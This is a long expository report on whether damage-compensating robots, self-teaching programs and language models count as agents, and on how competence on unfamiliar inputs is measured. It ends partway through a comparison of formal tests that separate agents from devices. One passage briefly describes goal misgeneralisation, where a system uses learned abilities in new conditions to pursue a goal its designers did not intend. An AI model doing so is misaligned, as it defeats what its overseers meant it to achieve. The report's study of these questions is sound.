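# Whether self-repairing and self-teaching machines are agents, and how their competence on unfamiliar problems is studied

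## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Researchers disagree about what else a system needs to count as an agent. Some robots keep working after damage that nobody planned for, and some programs solve problems for which nobody wrote a solution. Both abilities bear on the dispute. Agents are usually contrasted with devices, which are systems best described by a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, without reference to goals. The contrast comes from *Agents and Devices* (2018), which holds that every physical system can be described either way and proposes comparing how well each description fits the system's behavior.

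Four machines illustrate the range. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set point and switches a heater on or off. A game-playing program learned one computer game by playing it repeatedly, and its engineers then stopped all further learning. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that the researchers built and damaged. After losing a leg, it spends about a minute trying other ways to walk, then moves off with a new gait. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, plays a puzzle game without being told the rules.

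This report is about which self-repairing and self-teaching machines are agents, and how researchers find out whether a machine's competence extends to unfamiliar cases. Agency and this kind of competence don't always occur together. A program that names the animal in a photograph may do well on photographs unlike any it learned from, yet it doesn't act on anything or pursue a goal. A thermostat may count as an agent under a broad definition, even though it is useless for anything except heating one room.

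### Training, and what happens when it stops

Most of the machines in dispute are neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The multipliers are called weights. Engineers set them through training, an automated procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure. The measure for a picture classifier is how well its labels match the ones people gave, while for a game-playing program it is usually points. Learning from points by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

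A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. A thermostat's policy can be stated in one sentence, while a trained network's is spread across its weights and may take a long history into account. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), a study of walking robots, writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1})$. This is the probability of action $a$ at time $t$, given every state of the robot through time $t$ and every earlier action, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

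Engineers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after training, and the result is called a frozen model. A frozen model can still adapt to information it receives while in use, which is called in-context learning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) explains this with the example of a language model that sees a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and can supply the French. A robot's frozen policy can adapt in a similar way. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a four-legged robot, a fault that training had not included, the policy shifted to walking on the other three legs.

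Whether that should be called learning is unclear. Language models consist largely of repeating units called transformer blocks. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that running a block with the extra information gives the same result as making a small, specific change to some of its weights and running it without that information. The stored weights do not change, but the model behaves as if some of them had. So "frozen" means that engineers keep the weights fixed, and the term is a poor guide to how flexibly the model behaves.

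### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

A system's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and how often each kind occurred. Cases that differ systematically from this distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. A new case is not necessarily OOD. For example, if a classifier learned from one camera's photographs, a photograph taken with that camera the next day is new to it but much like those it has already seen.

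*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how much this matters. It used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier was trained on pictures from ten sites, then tested on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine sites not used in training. Both groups of sites had the same kinds of animals, in roughly similar proportions. Given whole pictures, the classifier got 19.06% wrong at the familiar sites and 41.04% wrong at the unfamiliar ones.

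A likely reason is that a fixed camera keeps photographing the same background, and models learn to exploit it, as *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) explains. A particular slope or bush can become a clue to the species. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at unfamiliar ones. The error at unfamiliar sites was still more than double, so the scenery outside the crop cannot be the whole explanation. Testing only at the ten familiar sites would have badly overstated how well this classifier performs.

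Classifiers have improved since. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested a newer system on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which had contributed to its training data. It named the right species in 90.1% of them, compared with 55.6% and 54.7% for two other models trained on the same regional pictures as the newer system. But the newer system also drew on more training overall, because it combined a general animal detector trained on millions of images from many projects with a classifier built on an existing large vision model.

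"Unfamiliar" is an awkward word for modern models because they go through several stages of training on different data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs stage by stage. An input $x$ is OOD with respect to stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, for instance if its probability $p_k(x)$ falls below a threshold $\tau_k$. This definition is hard to apply to proprietary language models because outsiders can often see only part of the data from pretraining, the first broad stage, or none of it.

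They then have little protection against contamination, which is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training data. Fergus could check for this. A search found 7,042 possible near-duplicates between the test and training pictures, and closer comparison ruled out all of them. Someone testing a commercial language model usually can't search its training set.

Researchers say a system shows capability generalisation when it can use a learned ability in cases unlike those it learned from. This is not always desirable, because the system can use that ability in new conditions to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

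### Repair and compensation

Repair means restoring a damaged part or function, whereas compensation means finding a new way to perform a task while the damage remains. The six-legged robot compensates by walking differently with its leg still missing. Cully and colleagues also tried the robot with a makeshift repair to the tip of one leg, but a person made that repair. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes an example of self-repair in the strict sense, in which robots made of simple modules shed broken parts and take in new ones from their surroundings or from other robots.

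A puncture-sealing tyre repairs itself, but nobody credits it with goals. Compensating for damage seems to be better evidence of agency than repair, because the machine achieves the same end by different means.

The literature does not distinguish repair from compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses "self-repair" for what happens when researchers disable one attention layer, a step in a language model's computation, and another layer makes up for it. This is compensation, because the disabled layer stays disabled. The term better fits a more recent case. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a comment on a paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, describes a language model that can adjust its own weights. When the researchers gave it a broken version to mend, it fixed the fault.

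Rehabilitation medicine has struggled with the same two terms, "recovery" and "compensation", for longer. In *How deep is your recovery?*, Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026) point out that the choice between them depends on how one defines the task and which level one examines. A stroke patient who moves a glass with the healthy arm has recovered the ability to move a glass, but has compensated for the loss of the other arm. If a patient gets the hand to the glass by bending the trunk forward, the hand's movement has recovered but the elbow's has not. Similarly, the robot has recovered much of its lost ability to walk, although the leg itself has not recovered at all. A claim that a machine "recovered" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was recovered.

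### Three meanings of "without instructions"

The claim that a machine solved a problem without instructions can mean that no programmer wrote the steps, that no one stated the task or its rules, or that no human supplied feedback. A machine can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. In all three cases, a designer may still have set the objective, the space of possible solutions, or both.

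Before the robot went to work, a search in simulation filled a map with about 13,000 gaits, and after the damage the robot tried promising ones until one was good enough. No programmer wrote the steps of the resulting limp, but Cully and colleagues had defined the possible gaits and the standard for judging them. They defined each gait by 36 numbers that govern how far each joint swings and when, distinguished gaits on the map by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, and counted faster walking as better.

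The language model in ARC-AGI-3 is the best example of a machine that isn't told its task. It sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, picks an action from a short list, and sees what changes. *Sensi* (2026), which describes a system for playing these games, stresses that the model isn't told what the actions mean either, so it has to find out what each one does. The Foundation's standard prompt does include the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what counts as winning each game, but the games' designers decided that in advance, along with which moves exist.

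People can also guide a model through its harness, the software that gives it inputs, memory and tools during a task. A harness written by someone who has studied the games may contain much of the solution, so the Foundation uses no harness for its official scores.

The LocoFormer policy got no human feedback on its steps while it learned. It trained in simulation on randomly generated robot bodies, graded by a formula that people had written. The formula rewards movement that follows the command and subtracts penalties for heavy motor use, jerky actions and movements that could damage the hardware. The six-legged robot also does without a human judge, since it estimates its own speed with an onboard depth camera. But a thermostat runs for years without human feedback too, so the absence of such feedback is not, by itself, strong evidence that a machine is an agent.

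### No agreed meaning of "agent"

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare how two leading laboratories define agents. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they do the work. OpenAI's definition emphasizes delegation, in which a user hands over a task and the system completes it. Anthropic's emphasizes whether the model or a program written beforehand decides the steps.

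The two definitions differ further when read in their full documents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* adds that an agent uses an LLM to manage its work and has access to tools, and that simple chatbots and classifiers are not agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which predefined code fixes the path, and acknowledges that people define "agent" in several ways.

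Taken literally, both definitions exclude three of the four machines because they have no language model. The robot that finds its own way of walking is excluded along with the thermostat. The language model in the puzzle game roughly fits Anthropic's definition, but it fits OpenAI's less easily because it is not acting on anyone's behalf and the official test supplies no tools. The companies wrote these definitions for engineers building products, so the poor fit is not a fault, but the definitions cannot settle what a self-taught or damaged machine is.

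Older definitions don't help either, for the opposite reason. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes all four machines. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) reports that other early authors set stricter conditions, variously requiring mobility, benevolence, rationality, or that the agent never knowingly communicate a falsehood, and that a 1999 survey found general agreement only that autonomy was central.

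Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that "A thermostat pursues a temperature", though it grants that nobody yet has a precise definition of a goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says a thermostat is not an agent, because it compares the temperature with the set point without appraising whether the difference matters. *Discovering Agents* (2022) asks what would happen if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat would keep switching as before, so by this test it is not an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are one, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Most game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning are in the same position as the thermostat, since they would change their policy only if someone retrained them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*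 (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a chosen frame of reference.

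## What philosophers and biologists require of an agent

Researchers who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent mostly disagree about where an agent's goals must come from. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees because somebody set it to 20, whereas a bacterium swims towards sugar because without food it would stop rebuilding itself and die. Some philosophers and biologists think a system is an agent only if its goals come from its own need to survive, as the bacterium's do. Others think a designer can supply the goal, and they look at how the system pursues it. The first group tends to give more weight to self-repair, and the second to learning.

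### Three conditions modelled on living cells

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give a detailed version of the first view. They found that existing definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment, and they derived three conditions for agency from this idea.

The first requirement is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. Most objects don't do this. For example, a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If a system needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer to draw its own, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds the membrane that separates it from everything else. A robot usually counts as one thing only because its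 parts are fastened together and its designer judges them as a whole.

The system must also be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. It is surprisingly hard to pin down. Energy use won't do as a measure, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical influence won't do either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it follow almost the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker idea, that an agent sometimes changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other:

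$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S),\quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. System and environment play the same role in the first two equations. The third introduces an asymmetry, because for a limited period $T$ the system's state changes some of those conditions, labelled $p$. The diver's leg muscles do this at the edge of the cliff, and gravity then causes the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, so the equations don't yet provide a test.

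The last condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate its activity by its own norms. A system with norms can fail to meet them, as a bacterium does when it finds no food, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's body but serve no norm, so they aren't actions. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close, the kitten gets the warmth it needs, but it isn't the agent because the mother does the pulling. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions.

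Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that adjusts its interactions with its environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. Each process in the network depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated.

Machines fit this definition poorly. The six-legged robot that learns to limp is arguably the source of its movements, since it changes how its legs meet the ground. But nothing in the robot would decay any faster if it never walked again, and its engineers chose speed as the measure of success. Learning doesn't help much, since Barandiaran and colleagues state that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency. This excludes even a skilled game-playing program trained to maximise points.

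### Why self-repair matters in this tradition, and why it is not enough

This tradition treats repair as stronger evidence of agency than compensation, because constantly replacing its own parts is what makes a cell an individual and gives it something to lose.

Still, a system could maintain itself without being an agent. Alvaro Moreno, a philosopher of biology, calls a system autonomous if it actively maintains its identity, for instance by adjusting its internal organisation. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, use his account to explain that an agent must also act on its surroundings and change them to its own benefit. A cell maintains itself when it patches its membrane, but when it swims away from a poison, it also acts on its surroundings, or at least on its relation to them.

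In the simplest organisms, self-construction and outward activity are hard to separate. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) describe them as two aspects of one organisation, which rely on the same chemical transformations. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, add that coping with disturbances requires regulation. They argue that this is second-order control, in which one process adjusts the processes that produce and maintain the organism's parts. This helps to explain why a puncture-sealing tyre is a weak case. The sealant fills the hole, but the tyre has no ongoing self-production to regulate.

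Engineers can build self-maintenance and outward activity separately. The limping robot, for example, acts on the world without maintaining its body. The modular robots that shed broken parts and pick up new ones do some of both, so they come closer to Moreno's picture than the other machines discussed so far. But they don't make their modules, and a module left on a bench still works, whereas an enzyme outside its cell soon degrades.

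Roboticists use "autonomous" in a weaker sense, which causes some confusion. Froese and Di Paolo distinguish behavioural autonomy, in which a system's behaviour is independent of the experimenter in some relevant way, from constitutive autonomy, in which a system makes and sustains its own identity under precarious conditions. Robots routinely have behavioural autonomy. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, requires both a self-producing organisation and a built-in goal, and finds that so far only organisms have both.

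Soto and Sonnenschein go further and doubt that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own. In their view, any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it. They point out that software can run on different hardware, while an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials, and that every organism descends from earlier organisms. These differences are real, but it is less clear why an agent would need either feature. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), is more hopeful and argues that people building artificial agents can learn from how biology produced natural ones.

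### Accounts that do not require self-maintenance

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a much less biological standard in 2004. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to its environment; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that experience can change the rules by which it operates. They do not require an agent to keep itself in existence, so self-repair would count only if it involved these abilities. A fixed repair routine might not involve adaptability.

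A learning machine does well by this standard, at least while it is learning, but the case is less clear once its weights are frozen. Someone watching a frozen robot policy sees the robot change its gait after a knee locks, while an engineer inspecting the weights sees no change. Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to them, contrasts the user's view with the designer's. It describes a system controlled by a table of rules and argues that if the system can't modify the table, the designer can see a difference from a human that the user may miss. The broader claim that agency is relative to a frame of reference also has a mathematical version.

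Russell and Norvig's textbook defines agents very broadly but autonomy more narrowly. A system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it learns for itself. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* adopts this criterion for high autonomy. By this standard, a machine that follows a factory-written repair routine has little autonomy, even if the routine works perfectly. The six-legged robot has more, because it finds a limping gait by trial and error. It is hard to say how much more, since the robot searches among gaits that it prepared in a simulator its engineers supplied.

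The textbook's criterion also concerns knowledge and does not specify whose goal that knowledge must serve. A program could discover every good move in a game by itself even though its programmers gave it the goal of winning. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept that the program is autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense but deny that it is an agent.

Daniel Dennett's approach, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat a system as having beliefs and goals and see whether that helps to predict or explain what it does. This avoids the question of origin. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports that Dennett regards the further question of whether the autonomy is authentic as pointless, if not meaningless. Dung uses a similar test for a minimal kind of goal-directedness. It helps to suppose that a chess program wants to capture the queen, but not that a pocket calculator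 wants to get its sums right, because there is no state that the calculator keeps seeking out.

On this view, damage can show whether attributing a goal to a machine helps predict its behaviour. While the six-legged robot is intact, a description of its usual gait is enough to predict its movements, and mentioning a goal adds little. Once the robot loses a leg, that description fails, but anyone who assumes it is trying to walk fast can still predict that it will test other gaits and keep one that works. By contrast, assuming that the punctured tyre wants to stay inflated adds nothing to what can be predicted from the properties of the sealant.

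The intentional stance seems to make agency depend on how much the observer knows. Someone with the robot's complete code could predict its limp without mentioning a goal. Dung replies that the patterns are objective, even though seeing them requires the intentional stance. Mathematical tests of agency try to make the comparison between descriptions with and without goals precise.

### Agency by degrees

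Dung considers being predictable in this way only part of agency. He proposes five dimensions of agency, and a system can score high on some and low on others. The table shows roughly his view of game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning, along with an assessment of the six-legged robot by the same standards.

| Dimension | What raises the score | Game-playing program | Six-legged robot |
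|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same state in varied conditions; at the high end, weighing the value of possible outcomes | Present: it seeks points | Present, in a simple form: it favours gaits it expects to be fast |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour; learning about the world | Present: it acts without prompts and has learned its policy | Present: it learns from its own trials |
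| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Low: it affects only a virtual world | Higher: it moves a physical body |
| Planning | Learning to take steps that pay off only later | Present: it can give up points now for more later | Little: it looks for a gait that works now |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and being able to reflect on them | No clear sign | No clear sign |

It would be odd to ask which of the two is more of an agent overall, and Dung thinks such questions don't always have an answer. Self-repair is not a separate dimension of agency, but it can show goal-directedness, because Dung includes bodily states among the things a system may seek to preserve when something disturbs them. A machine that restored its body in many different circumstances would count as goal-directed, regardless of who wanted it restored.

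van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), wants the word "agent" to cover less. She objects to a broad definition that Floridi and Sanders also gave, on which an agent is anything that initiates a change in its environment. They granted that on this definition a person is no different from an earthquake. But then "agent" tells us little more than "cause" or "force" would. Her objection is fair to that definition, though it doesn't obviously touch their three criteria, since earthquakes don't learn new rules from experience.

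Following the philosopher Helen Steward, van Lier proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but when it eats, which way it goes and how fast it moves are up to it. Van Lier finds the self-driving laboratory harder to classify. In such a laboratory, an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments, has a robotic platform carry them out and learns from the results. It works independently, but within a routine that people have largely fixed, so this could be called autonomy or just high-level automation. Van Lier leaves the question open, and argues that a narrow definition of an agent is useful because it makes people confront it.

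van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn this into a threshold. An agent's actions and goals must depend on what it is able to do, on its environment, and on its "accessible history", meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They deliberately leave out life and consciousness. They also say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but lack the relevant kind of autonomy, because their responses seem to depend on their species and not on individual experience.

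The bacterium, Barandiaran and colleagues' model example of an agent, therefore doesn't reach this threshold, and neither would a machine that rebuilt itself for centuries by following a routine set at the factory. A learning machine has a better chance, but its history would have to shape its goals as well as its methods, and the limping robot's history shapes only the way it walks.

### Whose norms count

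The best argument for requiring an agent to have its own norms concerns failure. When a thermostat fails, the people in the room get cold, but nothing happens to the thermostat. Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge the success of the system's actions. If only the creator can judge this, it is natural to say that the goal was the creator's.

Objecting that a norm came from outside isn't enough, though, because people get many of their norms from their parents and neighbours. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a social norm may come from elsewhere, as long as the individual internalises it, acts on it, and succeeds or fails in a way that affects them. This concession suggests that a designer could supply a machine's norm, if failing to meet it mattered to the machine.

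Suppose a robot has to reach a charging dock before its battery dies. The designer chose this arrangement, but the robot's failure, unlike a thermostat's, would end its activity. The robot still falls short of the full definition of an agent, because its parts don't sustain one another and it works again as soon as someone charges it. Training a neural network is a weaker case. Poor scores change the network's weights, but a network with bad weights persists just as well as one with good weights. If engineers delete the bad one, they are enforcing their own standard.

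The requirement that agents maintain themselves is also hard to apply to people. Tomczyk points out that writing a book or voting in an election doesn't directly serve bodily survival. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that norms can also come from other self-sustaining patterns, such as habits, which persist because the creature keeps exercising them. This makes the theory more plausible for humans, but also more permissive. If a network of habits can give rise to norms in an animal, it isn't obvious why a robot's learned behaviours couldn't do the same, provided that they sustained one another and broke down without use. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues described this as an almost unexplored opportunity for robotics.

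Tomczyk argues more directly that an autonomous system need not be biologically alive, because the three conditions don't mention life. When someone solves a problem with a smartphone, the person and the phone each respond to what the other has just done. She treats the pair as one system that sets its own boundary through this coupling, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to it. The pair as a whole is not alive, because the phone isn't. Similarly, she argues that a group of people can make and enforce its own norms without being an organism.

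Tomczyk's examples show at most that an agent can have non-living parts. She grants that it is the living members that satisfy the conditions, and she leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment. She doesn't rule out an artificial agent, and expects one would function like an organism without being biologically alive.

Enactivists, who hold that cognition arises from a body's active engagement with its surroundings, can reply that her examples lack precariousness. A system is precarious in their sense if its processes would stop without the network that sustains them, so that it has to keep working against its own breakdown. A phone isn't precarious in this sense, because it keeps running when its user puts it down. The management scholar John Mingers makes a related objection that a group doesn't produce its own members. If the enactivists are right, a machine would need to depend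 on its own activity in roughly the way a cell does, but it wouldn't have to be biological. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary.

One of the enactivists' own examples raises a further problem for them. Fred Cummins, whom Tomczyk discusses, observes that if the kitten and its mother are treated as a single system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside the system and all three conditions hold. Likewise, a robot together with its designers is a system whose norms come from within, much as the thermostat together with its designers passed the test in *Discovering Agents*. If observers may choose where to draw the boundary, they can turn a borrowed norm into the system's own by including the norm's source. Enactivists therefore need a principled limit on that choice. Their best candidate is mutual dependence between processes,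 which is strict enough to exclude nearly every existing machine.

### Whether language models qualify

In *Transforming Agency* (2024; journal version 2025), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to systems like ChatGPT. They find that a language model fails on individuality, partly because it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever runs on it. They say the model also fails on normativity, because engineers choose the error measure that training reduces, and nothing threatens the model if it performs badly.

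A language model only partly meets the requirement that an agent be the source of its own activity. It runs only when prompted, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and added memory, planning and tools let it control more of what follows. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to act.

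Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They observed that language models scored far below humans on tests of agent-like work, but models have since become much better at long tasks. They also wrote that a model never detects its mistake unless someone prompts it, although they note elsewhere that newer "reasoning" models often have self-evaluation built in. Neither point affects their main conclusion, because doing a task better doesn't give a model any stake in the result. They concede that language models can comfortably count as agents under a different philosophy of mind, in which having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world.

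Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start from Floridi and Sanders's criteria and reach a similarly negative conclusion. They argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency because they pursue pre-programmed objectives and can't adapt dynamically to new contexts or modify their behaviour autonomously. In-context learning shows that the claim about adaptation is too strong. Floridi and Sanders's criteria don't rule out pre-programmed objectives, so Formosa and colleagues have in effect added a requirement about whose norms count.

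The language model that repaired a broken version of itself is a harder case for both papers. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models lack individuality because a model is neither produced by its own activity nor even directly affected by it. A model that rewrites its own weights is directly affected by its activity. But the repair was the researchers' goal, and the model would have continued to exist just as securely without it.

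## Formal tests that separate agents from devices

Philosophers who accept that a designer can supply an agent's goal still need a way to tell whether a machine is pursuing one. Since 2018, researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, have tried to do this by calculation or experiment. They start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if assuming it has one helps to predict its behaviour, and they don't ask whether the system maintains itself. Their tests give conflicting answers for self-taught machines with frozen weights. Much of the conflict is about whether to judge a system by what it does or by what it would do if its actions had different effects.

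### Comparing two predictions of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg, in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting the same actions. One uses a collection of fixed rules, each of which turns inputs directly into outputs. The other uses a collection of goals, each with a policy that pursues it. The observer doesn't know which rule or goal is the right one, so each collection predicts by taking a weighted average, or mixture, of its members. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

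$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions under the mixture of goal-seekers, and $M_d$ is their probability under the mixture of fixed rules. The formula assumes that the observer initially considered the two descriptions equally likely.

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each goal-seeker heads for one balloon but may make mistakes, and the observer treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a system makes $T$ moves and each is the only best move available, averaging over the error rates gives a likelihood of $1/(T+1)$.

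A device, by contrast, responds only to its context, which is the kind of cell ahead of it together with the direction of its last move. For each context $c$, the observer treats every possible set of probabilities for the four moves as equally likely, which gives

$$M_d=\prod_c \frac{3!\;T_{c,1}!\;T_{c,2}!\;T_{c,3}!\;T_{c,4}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

where $T_{c,i}$ is how often the system made move $i$ in that context and $T_c$ is how often it met the context.

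Suppose the triangle moves right ten times, towards a balloon. The four goals are equally likely, so the agent description gives these moves a likelihood of about $\tfrac14\times\tfrac1{11}=0.0227$. The other three goals add almost nothing to this if the moves were wrong for reaching them. All ten moves fall in one context, with an empty cell ahead and a last move to the right, so the device description gives $3!\cdot10!/13!=0.0035$. The probability of "agent" is $0.0227/(0.0227+0.0035)$, or about 0.87. It was 0.70 after five moves. After the first move it was 0.50, because the other three goals still contributed to the likelihood and both descriptions gave the move a likelihood of $\tfrac14$. Once those goals add almost nothing, the odds in favour of "agent" after $T$ moves are about $(T+2)(T+3)/24$.

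The difference is larger when the route bends. Suppose the triangle goes right five times, meets a wall, and then goes up five times to reach the balloon. The agent likelihood is unchanged as long as each move was the only best one, but the device description now has to cover three contexts, and its likelihood falls to about 0.00013. The probability of "agent" rises to 0.994.

The table shows their results for six longer runs. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of the likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 7 means one likelihood is about 1,100 times the other.

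| What the triangle does | Fixed rules | Goal-seekers | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
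| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The fifth run counts as an agent's only because the observer allowed for the goal to change. Without that allowance, the goal-seekers' figure was 92.14 and the fixed rules predicted better. Random movement is hard to predict under either description, so the small preference for "device" there is only weak evidence.

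Orseau and colleagues also discuss two systems outside the grid, the thermostat and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat when it is colder than the set point" and "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, is easier to classify as an agent. Although it is frozen and merely reacts to the position on the board, "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description, while a mechanical one would consist mostly of a huge list of weights. Not everyone would accept this classification. Lassiter and Bent describe a test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent, that gives its lowest grade for purpose to systems that represent no goal and only react.

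The natural way to extend the calculation beyond a toy grid is to include every rule that a computer could follow and give shorter programs more weight. The problem is that a program for a device can contain a general-purpose interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well. Everything may then look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for time spent planning, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. An observer has to make these choices before seeing any behaviour, and they can affect whether a system is judged to be an agent.

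### Changing the world and watching the policy

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes systems that do exactly what a goal-seeker would do but have no goal. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

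Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chances of finding it are

$$\text{right: } 0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70 \qquad \text{left: } 0.75\times0.1+0.25\times0.9=0.30$$

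so the mouse should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse ends up where it intended only a quarter of the time. In that case, the best way to reach the right-hand square is to set off to the left.

The mouse can only adapt to changes it can find out about. Suppose researchers put it in the same three squares over and over. If they change the cheese's usual location for all later trials, the mouse can learn this and change its habits, but it can't adapt if they move the cheese in a single trial after its habits have settled. The test for agency uses lasting changes, which Kenton and colleagues call mechanism interventions.

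The same experiments can separate a goal from a means. Suppose researchers hand out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure for finding decisions and goals in a causal diagram, and prove that the procedure is correct under certain assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which is a demanding requirement for a real mouse or network.

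They have two objections to Orseau and colleagues' approach. The first is that it can't separate agents from devices when there are very few possible behaviours, because "go right" is already as short as a description can be. For example, when the grid-world formulas are applied to two possible moves, one context and two opposite goals, $T$ moves to the right have a likelihood of $1/(T+1)$ under both the agent and device descriptions. The probability of "agent" therefore stays at exactly one half, no matter how many moves are observed.

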